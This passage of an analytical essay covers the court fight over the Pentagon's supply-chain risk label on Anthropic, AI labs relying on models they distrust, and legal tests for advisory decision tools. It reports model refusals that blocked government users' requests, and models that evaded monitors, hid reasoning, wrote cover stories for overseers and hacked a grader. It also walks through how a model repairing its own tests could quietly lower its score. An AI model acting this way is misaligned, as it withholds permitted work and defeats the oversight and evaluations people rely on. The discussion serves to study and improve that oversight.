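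The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, made under a 2018 law, by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk in the continued use of Claude. According to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), Katsas noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also found that the department had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's views on regulation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail.

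Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The two rulings mainly concern different failures. Lin asked whether Anthropic might sabotage its own product, while the majority gave weight to the possibility that Claude might refuse an order at a critical moment. The best argument for the majority's view is that a refusal can wreck an operation even if everyone at Anthropic means well. But the evidence for this risk is limited. The refusals Lin described involved the commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them. The military used a separate version with different safeguards, and Anthropic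 had heard only praise for its performance.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the government in the appeal, argues more broadly that a company cannot expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. If so, an officer might have had to wait for a company's permission during an attack. Anthropic replies that it never objected to a particular operation and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. A customer that dislikes a contract term can decline the contract without declaring the seller a security risk.

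On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court reverses this ruling too, the department can keep Claude out under the 2018 law.

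### Whether continued use disproves distrust

Anthropic told the appeals court that the department was contradicting itself by requiring Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it. Taken alone, this is weak evidence that the department's distrust was insincere. Like Tallant's host, who is stuck with a caterer she no longer trusts, the department had no ready alternative. It was fighting a war with only one usable model on its classified networks, so it might have acted this way even if it sincerely feared its supplier.

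Lin concluded that other conduct by the government was inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. She cited Hegseth's threat to treat Anthropic as essential. She also cited a 4 March email in which Michael wrote to Amodei about a new contract, "I think we are very close here". He sent it the day after the formal designation and two days after the date of his memo describing Anthropic as hostile. Her third example was the government's later talks with Anthropic about using Mythos.

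How much each action proves depends on which motive it is meant to test.

| What officials did | If they feared sabotage | If they feared Claude's limits | If they wanted to punish a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept Claude running during the phase-out | Plausible without a substitute | Plausible without a substitute | Plausible |
| Pursued a new contract after the designation | Hard to explain | Plausible if the contract removed the limits | Plausible once the punishment was public |
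| Adopted Mythos at the NSA | Hard to explain unless the NSA isolated it | Plausible for work the limits did not affect | Plausible if the NSA needed it |
| Barred contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic | Goes further than the fear requires | Hard to explain | Easy to explain |

The email is the best evidence against the claim that the government feared sabotage. In court the government argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed. If Michael had believed that on 4 March, he would have had no reason to be pleased that a contract was close, because no contract could have made the company safe. The government replied that officials bent on retaliation would not have kept negotiating. Lin saw two separate efforts, one to reach a deal in private and another to make an example of Anthropic in public.

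The Mythos talks are weaker evidence, because different people took part. White House officials and the NSA may have wanted the model while Hegseth's office did not, and Axios reports that some in the administration simply wanted the fight to end. Brunsson describes this kind of unplanned inconsistency.

The department's conduct makes it unlikely that officials really feared sabotage. They may still have sincerely believed that Anthropic's limits would interfere with military operations, and the appeals court accepted a version of that belief. Continued use does not show whether the belief was sincere or an excuse, because officials would have needed Claude in March either way.

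### From one supplier to several

In September, Michael said it had been a mistake for the department to be "solely reliant on one model", regardless of who made it. The department has since reached agreements with OpenAI, Google and SpaceX to put their models on classified networks. These agreements should shorten the next withdrawal, but only if staff test Maven's tools with a second model before they need it. Palantir says its software can work with any model, but that did not help in March, when the classified network had only one.

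Having several models does not reduce the department's dependence on Palantir, whose platform connects them to Maven. The department has asked for $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system in its 2027 budget. If the department stopped using Palantir, it would have to replace the map, the data connections and the tools staff have built, as well as the language model.

Changing suppliers also does not remove the uncertainty that troubled the appeals judges. At the hearing Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", but the government conceded before Lin that Claude's technology was no riskier than that of any other model of its kind. A memo Hegseth issued in January requires every AI contract to allow "any lawful use", which should prevent another dispute over a supplier's terms, but a model could still refuse a request or give a wrong answer.

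## AI companies that rely on models they do not trust

Anthropic itself depends on Claude, the model the Defense Department spent months removing. Its staff use Claude to write software, test new versions of Claude and analyse the results. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that by June 2026 AI models were "writing most of the code at major AI companies".

Anthropic also publishes reasons to be careful with these models. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, states that the model sometimes took risky actions while coding without asking the user first. The model had also become better at finishing suspicious side tasks without setting off automated monitors. Anthropic still judged the model well aligned overall, with misbehaviour about as rare as in its predecessor, and released it.

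A company officially distrusts a model when it withholds the model from the public or bars it from certain work. Doubts in a system card do not count, because they restrict nothing. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, and in November it announced that a model was barred from certain work.

### How a model could distort its own test

The Opus 4.6 system card has a short passage on "evaluation integrity under time pressure". Anthropic writes that it used the model extensively, through its coding tool Claude Code, to "debug its own evaluation infrastructure", analyse results and repair faults when time was short. It acknowledges the risk that a misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend, "could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities".

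Evaluation infrastructure is the software that runs a test. It gives the model each task and the tools to attempt it, enforces the time limit, checks the answers and adds up the score. Two results in the same system card show how much this software can affect a model's performance. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex scored 57.5 per cent with one test program and 64.7 per cent with another. On an automated test of AI research, Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with an experimental set of supporting tools as with the standard set.

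Repairing a test could change a safety decision. Suppose a company will add safeguards if a new model solves at least 60 of 100 difficult tasks. Ninety runs finish normally, and the model solves 58 of those tasks. The other ten runs crash because the test machine runs out of memory. With enough memory, the model would have solved six more. The release is due the next day, so an engineer asks the model to fix the crashes.

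| What the fix does with the ten crashed runs | Solved | Counted | Score | Safeguards added? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records them as failures | 58 | 100 | 58% | No |
| Leaves them out | 58 | 90 | 64% | Yes |
| Adds memory and repeats them | 64 | 100 | 64% | Yes |

Recording the crashes as failures takes perhaps one line of code. The change stops the error messages and is easy to defend, since the model did not finish those tasks. The engineer sees no errors and a score of 58. To find the problem, she would have to open the records of individual runs, but she had no time for that and asked the model to do it.

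The model could make this mistake without a hidden aim. But accidental mistakes should raise scores about as often as they lower them, whereas a model with a reason to look weak would make mistakes that lower them. People also check welcome results less carefully. JPMorgan's investment office did not closely check a spreadsheet that halved its calculated risk. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is also welcome, because it allows the company to release the model.

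As a partial safeguard, Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model from different points in training and, for many dangerous abilities, reports the highest score. This helps if one snapshot performs unusually badly, but a fault in the shared test software would lower every snapshot's score.

*Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) recounts Amodei's description of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their performance. This behavior was cruder than a misleading repair, and people noticed it.

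Anthropic gives two reasons for thinking the risk with Opus 4.6 was not significant. It believes that its current training is unlikely to produce models with dangerous, coherent aims of their own, and it found no evidence of such aims in this one. The second reason is partly circular, because some of the evidence came from evaluations the model had helped repair, but the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a safety lab, also tested the model. Neither reason covers ordinary mistakes, although Anthropic acknowledges that hurried teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

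A fault that hid some of Opus 4.6's ability would probably have changed little in this case, because its scores were already too high to make it look safe. The model had roughly reached the benchmark thresholds below which Anthropic could easily have ruled out the ability to automate an entry-level researcher's job, and it scored about 100 per cent on Cybench, a hacking test.

Anthropic based its conclusion about automated research mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 believed the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher, though some thought it might come close with better tools. Even if they had been a random sample, up to about 17 per cent of comparable staff could have disagreed, at 95 per cent confidence.

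Anthropic argued in a risk report that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. In its original review, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the argument relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including a staff survey, so most outsiders could not check it.

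Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*, credited Anthropic with publishing details that most companies would keep to themselves, but added that "transparency is not a substitute for oversight". This difference in disclosure makes companies hard to compare, because a developer that publishes nothing about how it repairs its tests may rely on its models as heavily as Anthropic does.

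### What Anthropic's later documents add

Anthropic continued to use Opus 4.6 to assess its successors. According to *Claude Opus 4.6*, an online guide to the Mythos Preview system card, the older model helped score Mythos Preview's proofs in a mathematics competition and reviewed transcripts of its behaviour. This is better than letting a model mark its own work, but two models from the same company may miss the same problems, and a weaker model may miss what a stronger one is doing. A human could find out how often Opus 4.6 misses something by marking a sample of the same transcripts without seeing its verdicts.

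In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophe remained low with its current safeguards, partly because Opus 4.8 did not go beyond the abilities of Mythos Preview. This judgement therefore depends partly on the earlier assessment of Mythos Preview, and any undetected fault in that assessment could carry over.

METR has since tried to measure how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results, which METR published on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR guessed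 that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much Anthropic depends on AI. If its rate of progress has risen from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI contributes 0.8. Without AI, the rate would fall to 1.2, and Anthropic would lose 40 per cent of its current progress. METR said it would not be surprised if the true rate were nearer 1.3 or 3. If AI still accounted for 80 per cent of the increase, the loss would be about 18 per cent at a rate of 1.3 and 53 per cent at a rate of 3.

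The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Anthropic's staff already used AI during the earlier period, so losing AI altogether would slow the company more than losing the recent acceleration. But a company that lost its models would move people and computing power to other work and recover part of the loss. The benchmark evidence is also uncertain. When METR included models from all developers, it calculated an acceleration of only 1.4 times. The figures for Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which could explain the gap.

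### Models that stay inside the company

More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be safely released (Mills, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 24 November 2026). The sources said that the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

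OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It added that its responsibility covered its own use of models and that it might slow down or hold back even if it lost out by doing so. Neither company disputed the employees' account in its reply. The sources are anonymous, though, and "many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. Worried employees also have more reason than others to talk to a reporter.

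A company can keep a model from the public and still use it for important work. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. This reliance was safe because others can check a proof line by line without trusting the model that wrote it. Research on the next model is harder to check. If a model suggests a change to the training method, the company may not find out for weeks whether the change was good, and a higher test score might hide a new fault.

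Staff at both companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. That would make the models harder for criminals to misuse, but only the company's staff and invited evaluators could notice when they behave badly. The company could also go on using models it officially distrusts to write its software and run its tests.

### What a 14-day wait could reveal

On 30 November Amodei announced that, for the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research meant to improve future models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents such waits as a way to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the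 wait could grow over time. Amodei also wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment, and it could provide evidence about dependence on AI that companies rarely produce. The evidence would be limited because staff can still use the previous model. Suppose a research group completes 100 experiments a week with the newest model, 90 with its predecessor and 40 with no AI. During the wait, the group would complete 10 fewer experiments a week, which understates its dependence on AI because it would complete 60 fewer without any model.

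Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, also say that such waits have a small effect because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. They calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, by 37 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that repeating the wait for each new model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. Anthropic's records could be used to test a central assumption in both, since a jump in research output on day 15 would mean that the newest model matters more than they assume.

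A jump on day 15 would still be hard to interpret. Staff might save up work for that day, or they might need several weeks to learn what a new model does well, so its value would show only later. Anthropic could address both problems by making a random half of its research teams wait another two weeks and comparing the two halves. If it also recorded every request for an exemption, it would learn which tasks staff thought the older model could not do.

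The wait applies only to research that aims to improve capabilities, so staff may still use a new model for safety work. The boundary between the two is unclear. Repairing evaluation software, for example, helps show both whether a model is dangerous and whether a new training method works. If the amount of work labelled "safety" rose sharply during each wait and fell again afterwards, staff would probably be complying with the rule by relabelling capabilities work. An auditor could check project records for this pattern without judging anyone's motives.

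Critics of the wait are more concerned about how little time it adds. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of self-improvement from a loss of control, so the 14-day waits would total 84 days. He objects that Amodei will not adopt a 60-day wait unless OpenAI and other competitors do too. That reluctance is weak evidence that Anthropic depends on its newest model, since a 60-day wait would be little handicap to a company that lost nothing by going without it. Amodei might also be unsure how large the handicap would be, and a published result from the 14-day wait would reduce that uncertainty.

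### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

System cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei acknowledged in September, in a passage that Ball quotes, that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Anthropic has responded by letting outsiders work inside the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, Anthropic said it had started giving a team from METR access like an employee's. It also works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

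Anthropic gives METR's six-person team equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto the team's conclusions, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive information. METR may say that Anthropic removed something and whether a finding depended on it.

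In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described an arrangement in which four organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) each work at the company within an agreed scope. They publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter as much as a redaction if OpenAI keeps using a model in the meantime.

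For its November study of research speed at Anthropic, METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

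Readers therefore know METR's conclusion and roughly what kind of evidence it is based on, but they cannot check the reasoning. METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another group of experts might well have reached a different conclusion from it.

The access still revealed how close Anthropic's estimate was to a twofold speed-up, which the public documents had obscured. In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have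 told readers more. The public statement was defensible, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.97.

### Whether the reliance is limited, tested and reviewed

A company can rely on a model it doubts without being careless, just as a bank relies on clerks but separates their duties. Anthropic can point to limits on its reliance, such as the 14-day wait, and to tests by outside organisations. An internal team that specialises in finding weaknesses in the company's safety arguments reviewed and criticised its assessment of Opus 4.6. Anthropic also wrote a separate report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version and found that it generally represented the evidence clearly.

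METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. All four companies took part, and METR states that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, none of them withheld information important to the report's conclusions. They were therefore willing to let an outsider examine their internal use at least once, but a pilot covering a single month cannot show what they do in the weeks before a release.

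In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. This disagreement is a good sign that the review is real. It would matter more if Anthropic had to act on it, for instance by tightening its controls whenever an evaluator judges that a model may have crossed a threshold.

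METR's reviewers used Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. Anthropic provided the models free but gave METR no money. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend on the company they evaluate. METR could presumably repeat the analysis with another developer's model, so the free access is convenient but not essential. Repeating the most important calculations that way would be a simple precaution.

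Evidence about the evaluation software would be more useful than another general assurance. To show that its reliance is limited, a company could list the parts of its test software that a model under test may not change, and let evaluators compare the list with the record of who changed what. Another team could check whether the tests are sound by rebuilding the most important ones without the model's help and comparing the results task by task. In the example of the ten crashed runs, totals of 58 and 64 might pass for ordinary variation, but a list of the individual tasks would show that ten never finished.

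Review is harder to prove, because a record of approval does not show that anyone read the code. The company could publish how long its engineers spent reviewing each change the model made to its test software, and how many of those changes they rejected. It could also mix a few deliberately faulty changes in with the real ones and count how many the engineers caught.

The company should also try to complete one full evaluation by its usual deadline without help from the model being tested. If it can, its engineers can reject the model's repairs whenever they have doubts. Otherwise, they will have to accept some repairs they do not understand or delay the release.

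## How the law decides whether a tool is only advisory

Calling a tool "advisory" can determine which laws apply to it. Many rules on automated decisions apply only if a system makes the decision or heavily influences it. An organisation that formally leaves the decision to a human may therefore avoid duties to explain the decision, audit the tool or offer an appeal. Those duties cost money and can expose mistakes, so both the supplier and the buyer have a reason to prefer the label.

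Suppose a welfare office uses a program that reads each application for a disability benefit, estimates from the applicant's record whether the claim is valid, and recommends granting or refusing it. A caseworker sees the recommendation next to the file and signs the decision. She may reject the recommendation without asking anyone, but she and her colleagues follow it in 95 per cent of cases. Five legal tests, two from the EU and one each from the US government, the UK and New York City, differ on whether this tool is only advisory because they use different criteria.

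### The GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A literal reading of "solely" would exempt the welfare office's decisions from this rule, because a caseworker signs every one.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) read the article more broadly in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and told it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

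The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The word "decision" was broad enough to cover a calculated probability, and SCHUFA produced that probability automatically. The score also affected OQ significantly, because the German court that referred the case had found that banks refused loans "in almost all cases" when the score was too low.

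The judges were worried that treating the score as a mere "preparatory act" would let both SCHUFA and the lender avoid the article, leaving a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain its score because only the lender would count as making the decision, and lenders generally don't have the information to explain it. Under the ruling, an agency may produce such scores only if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The person can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

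It is uncertain how far the judgment applies to the welfare office. The case concerned three parties, whereas the office runs its own tool and can presumably find out how it works. An office that bought its scores from a company would be much closer to OQ's lender. The judgment sets no percentage for the reliance required, and Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the court took the strength of the lenders' reliance from the referring court's description. Another national court could hear different evidence about another score and find that its users rely on it less.

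An overall agreement rate of 95 per cent may also be the wrong measure, because the court looked at what happened after a low score. Suppose the tool recommends refusing 200 of 1,000 applications, and caseworkers depart from its recommendations 50 times. If they granted 50 applications it recommended refusing, they followed only 75 per cent of its recommended refusals. If they instead refused 50 it recommended granting, they followed all of its recommended refusals. The overall agreement rate is the same in both cases, but only the second clearly matches the court's "almost all cases".

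Police risk scores such as VioGén generally fall outside the GDPR, under a separate EU directive on law enforcement that has similar restrictions.

### The EU AI Act's exemption

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists sensitive uses that the Act treats as high-risk, including evaluating whether people are eligible for essential public benefits. A company that supplies a system for such a use must manage the system's risks, test it and design it so that humans can oversee it.

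Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The Act was amended in July 2026, but this wording stands in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the new text. To qualify, the system must be intended for at least one of these purposes:

- performing a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type
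- improving the result of work that a human has already completed
- detecting patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it
- preparing for an assessment, for example by indexing a file

The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning one that uses personal data to evaluate things such as their health or behaviour.

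The caseworker's signature does not keep the welfare office's tool out of the high-risk category. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a supplier cannot avoid that category simply by requiring human involvement, because this does not change the system's purpose. A tool that produces a specific recommendation on a case plays a "decisive role" and is therefore not preparatory. One of the draft's examples of a high-risk system is a tool that analyses a claim for unemployment benefit and advises a case handler. The disability tool would also be high-risk because it profiles applicants.

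The 95 per cent figure doesn't affect the classification either, because classification depends on what the supplier intends before the system goes on sale. The tool would be high-risk even if caseworkers rejected half of its recommendations, so pointing to rejections, the easiest way to avoid the label, doesn't work. But relying on intent before sale is a problem for tools whose influence grows afterwards.

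For example, the European Commission would exempt a program that summarises medical reports for a case handler, on the basis that the handler must review the relevant information in them. But she may not have time to do so if her office allows ten minutes for each claim and the reports run to 60 pages. She will then probably read only the summary, and if it leaves out a diagnosis, the claimant may lose the benefit even though the program recommended nothing.

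The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The rules for Annex III systems will not apply until 2 December 2027, according to the updated timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Until then, Article 22 is the more immediate constraint on the office.

### The American and British tests

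In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memo M-25-21 to federal agencies. It treats AI as "high-impact" when the output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The output need not be the only principal basis, and a system can be high-impact even if a human oversees it. The memo gave agencies a year to put minimum practices in place for such systems, including testing before use, an impact assessment and a way for people to appeal.

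The memo presumes that AI used to decide on federal benefits is high-impact, though an agency's chief AI officer can find that a particular use does not meet the definition. If the welfare office were a federal agency, 95 per cent agreement would make that finding hard to defend. The memo would not apply if the office were a state agency running a state benefit.

The UK has replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act does not otherwise define "meaningful", although ministers can do so by regulation. An organisation may make most solely automated decisions, but it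 has to tell people about them and let them make their case, contest the result and have a human intervene.

Whether the law treats a tool as only advisory depends on what the caseworker does. Suppose a caseworker in one office reads the file, forms a view and usually finds that the tool's recommendation matches it, while a caseworker in another office clicks "accept" after 20 seconds. Both offices could report 95 per cent agreement with the tool, but only the second would clearly owe its applicants the safeguards for automated decisions.

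Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool in hiring or promotion must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's rules narrowed this phrase to cover only tools whose output is the sole factor in the decision, counts for more than any other single criterion, or overrules conclusions drawn from other factors, including a human's judgement.

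This law does not cover the benefits tool, but an employer could use a similar tool to recommend job applicants. Suppose the employer's written policy weights the tool's score at 30 per cent and the interview and references at 35 per cent each. The employer can argue that the law does not apply, even if seeing the score before the interview leads managers to follow the tool in 95 per cent of cases.

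| Test | What it asks | Does it cover the benefits tool? | Does the 95 per cent matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GDPR Article 22 after SCHUFA** | Does the decision draw strongly on the score? | Probably, if staff almost always follow recommended refusals | Yes, once split into grants and refusals |
| **EU AI Act, Article 6(3)** | What is the system intended to do? | Yes, from December 2027 | No |
| **US memo M-25-21** | Is the output a principal basis for the decision? | Presumably at a federal agency, not at a state one | Yes, as evidence |
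| **UK data protection law** | Did a human take a meaningful part? | Only if caseworkers don't properly review cases | Only as a reason to look closer |
| **New York City Local Law 144** | Does the output outweigh every other criterion? | No, because it covers only hiring and promotion | Not if the written weights decide |

The answers differ most for a conscientious office, where caseworkers study each file and still agree with the tool 95 per cent of the time. British law would treat the tool as advisory. The AI Act would class it as high-risk, and a court applying SCHUFA might treat the score itself as the decision. An office's claim that its tool is advisory is therefore unclear unless the office specifies which law it means.

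### Why a missing audit proves little in New York

Under Local Law 144, employers apply the test to themselves and do not have to report the answer, which can result in little public disclosure. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for candidates.

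The other 373 employers may have been complying with the law even though the students found no audit. An employer may have no audit because it uses no automated tool, or because it uses one but has decided that the score does not outweigh its other criteria. It may also have posted an audit where the students could not find it. Because the law does not require employers to declare that they have no covered tool, outsiders cannot distinguish these cases from an employer that ignored its duty. Based on the study, the share of the sample in breach could be anywhere from zero to 95 per cent, depending on how many of the 373 used a covered tool. The paper's title refers to this problem.

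Lawyers may also have advised some employers not to publish their audits. An audit that shows a large gap between the selection rates of two groups could help a rejected candidate who sues for discrimination, whereas the fine for a first violation of Local Law 144 is at most $500. An employer unsure whether the law's definition covers its tool may find it safer to decide that the tool only advises.

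In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance. The department also relied largely on complaints, which is a weak method because candidates seldom know that a tool has scored them.

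The two reviews of the same 32 companies are better evidence than the students' search because they show that the result depended heavily on how hard someone looked. The auditors described the 17 as "potential" cases. To confirm one, an investigator would have to see how the employer used the score, which they could not learn from a website.

The AI Act partly avoids this problem. A supplier that considers a listed system exempt must write down its reasons before selling the system and register it in an EU database. The Commission proposed dropping the registration, but *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the Parliament and the Council both put it back, with simplified content. National authorities can ask for the supplier's reasons and fine a supplier that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. An equivalent rule in New York would have required employers to record why their tools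 were not covered, and Wright's students could then have distinguished between employers that claimed an exemption and employers that had said nothing.

Registration has limits. Suppliers assess their own products, and a supplier that never admits its product falls under Annex III will not register it. The entry also describes the use the supplier intended, so a summary tool could be properly registered as exempt even if caseworkers at a welfare office have stopped reading the medical reports it summarizes.

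### Whether oversight rules legitimise bad tools

Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that these tests expect too much of human judgement. Of the 41 policy documents he surveyed from around the world, 20 restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 insist on human discretion, and 7 require human input to be "meaningful".

Green's first objection is that people are bad at checking a tool's advice. They accept wrong advice and override good advice, and training reduces the problem without removing it. Police in London judged three times as many matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct as actually were. Some studies found that explaining a tool's recommendations increased people's trust in them even when they were wrong. Agencies also usually adopt a tool because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the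 same staff to spot its mistakes. Green thinks this is harder than making the prediction oneself.

Green infers that oversight rules do harm by making flawed tools acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score, COMPAS, in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is useless if judges may not let it change a sentence, and that if they may, the court's worries about error and due process remain.

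The rules can also shift blame onto the people who use the tool. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed the investigation. The detective had investigated badly, but the chief and the suppliers had introduced the software, and the chief admitted it was wrong 96 per cent of the time. A rule that makes the detective responsible for catching errors gives the people who chose the tool a ready defence.

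Green also criticises guidance that treats frequent agreement with a tool as a sign that a decision is really automated. An office could respond by telling staff to disagree more often. Suppose a tool is right in 90 of 100 cases, and caseworkers reverse ten of its recommendations at random to protect its advisory status. On average, they change nine right answers to wrong ones and correct one wrong answer. The agreement rate falls to 90 per cent, and the number of correct decisions falls from 90 to 82.

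Green would have the agency justify the tool in writing before using it, instead of relying on the person at the screen. The agency would have to show that an algorithm suits the decision and produce evidence that the oversight it proposes works. It could not use the tool until the public had reviewed the justification and a democratic process had approved it.

One could reply that the evidence on human judgement is more mixed than Green's conclusion implies. Child-protection staff in Allegheny County caught faulty scores, as Green acknowledges, and the best bail judges improved on their algorithm. Green also cites evidence that results can improve when people decide before they see the computer's answer, as Agudo suggested for VioGén. These findings suggest that a law should specify the conditions for human review, such as time and independent information, instead of abandoning it. This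 is close to Green's own demand for evidence, so it amends his argument more than it refutes it.

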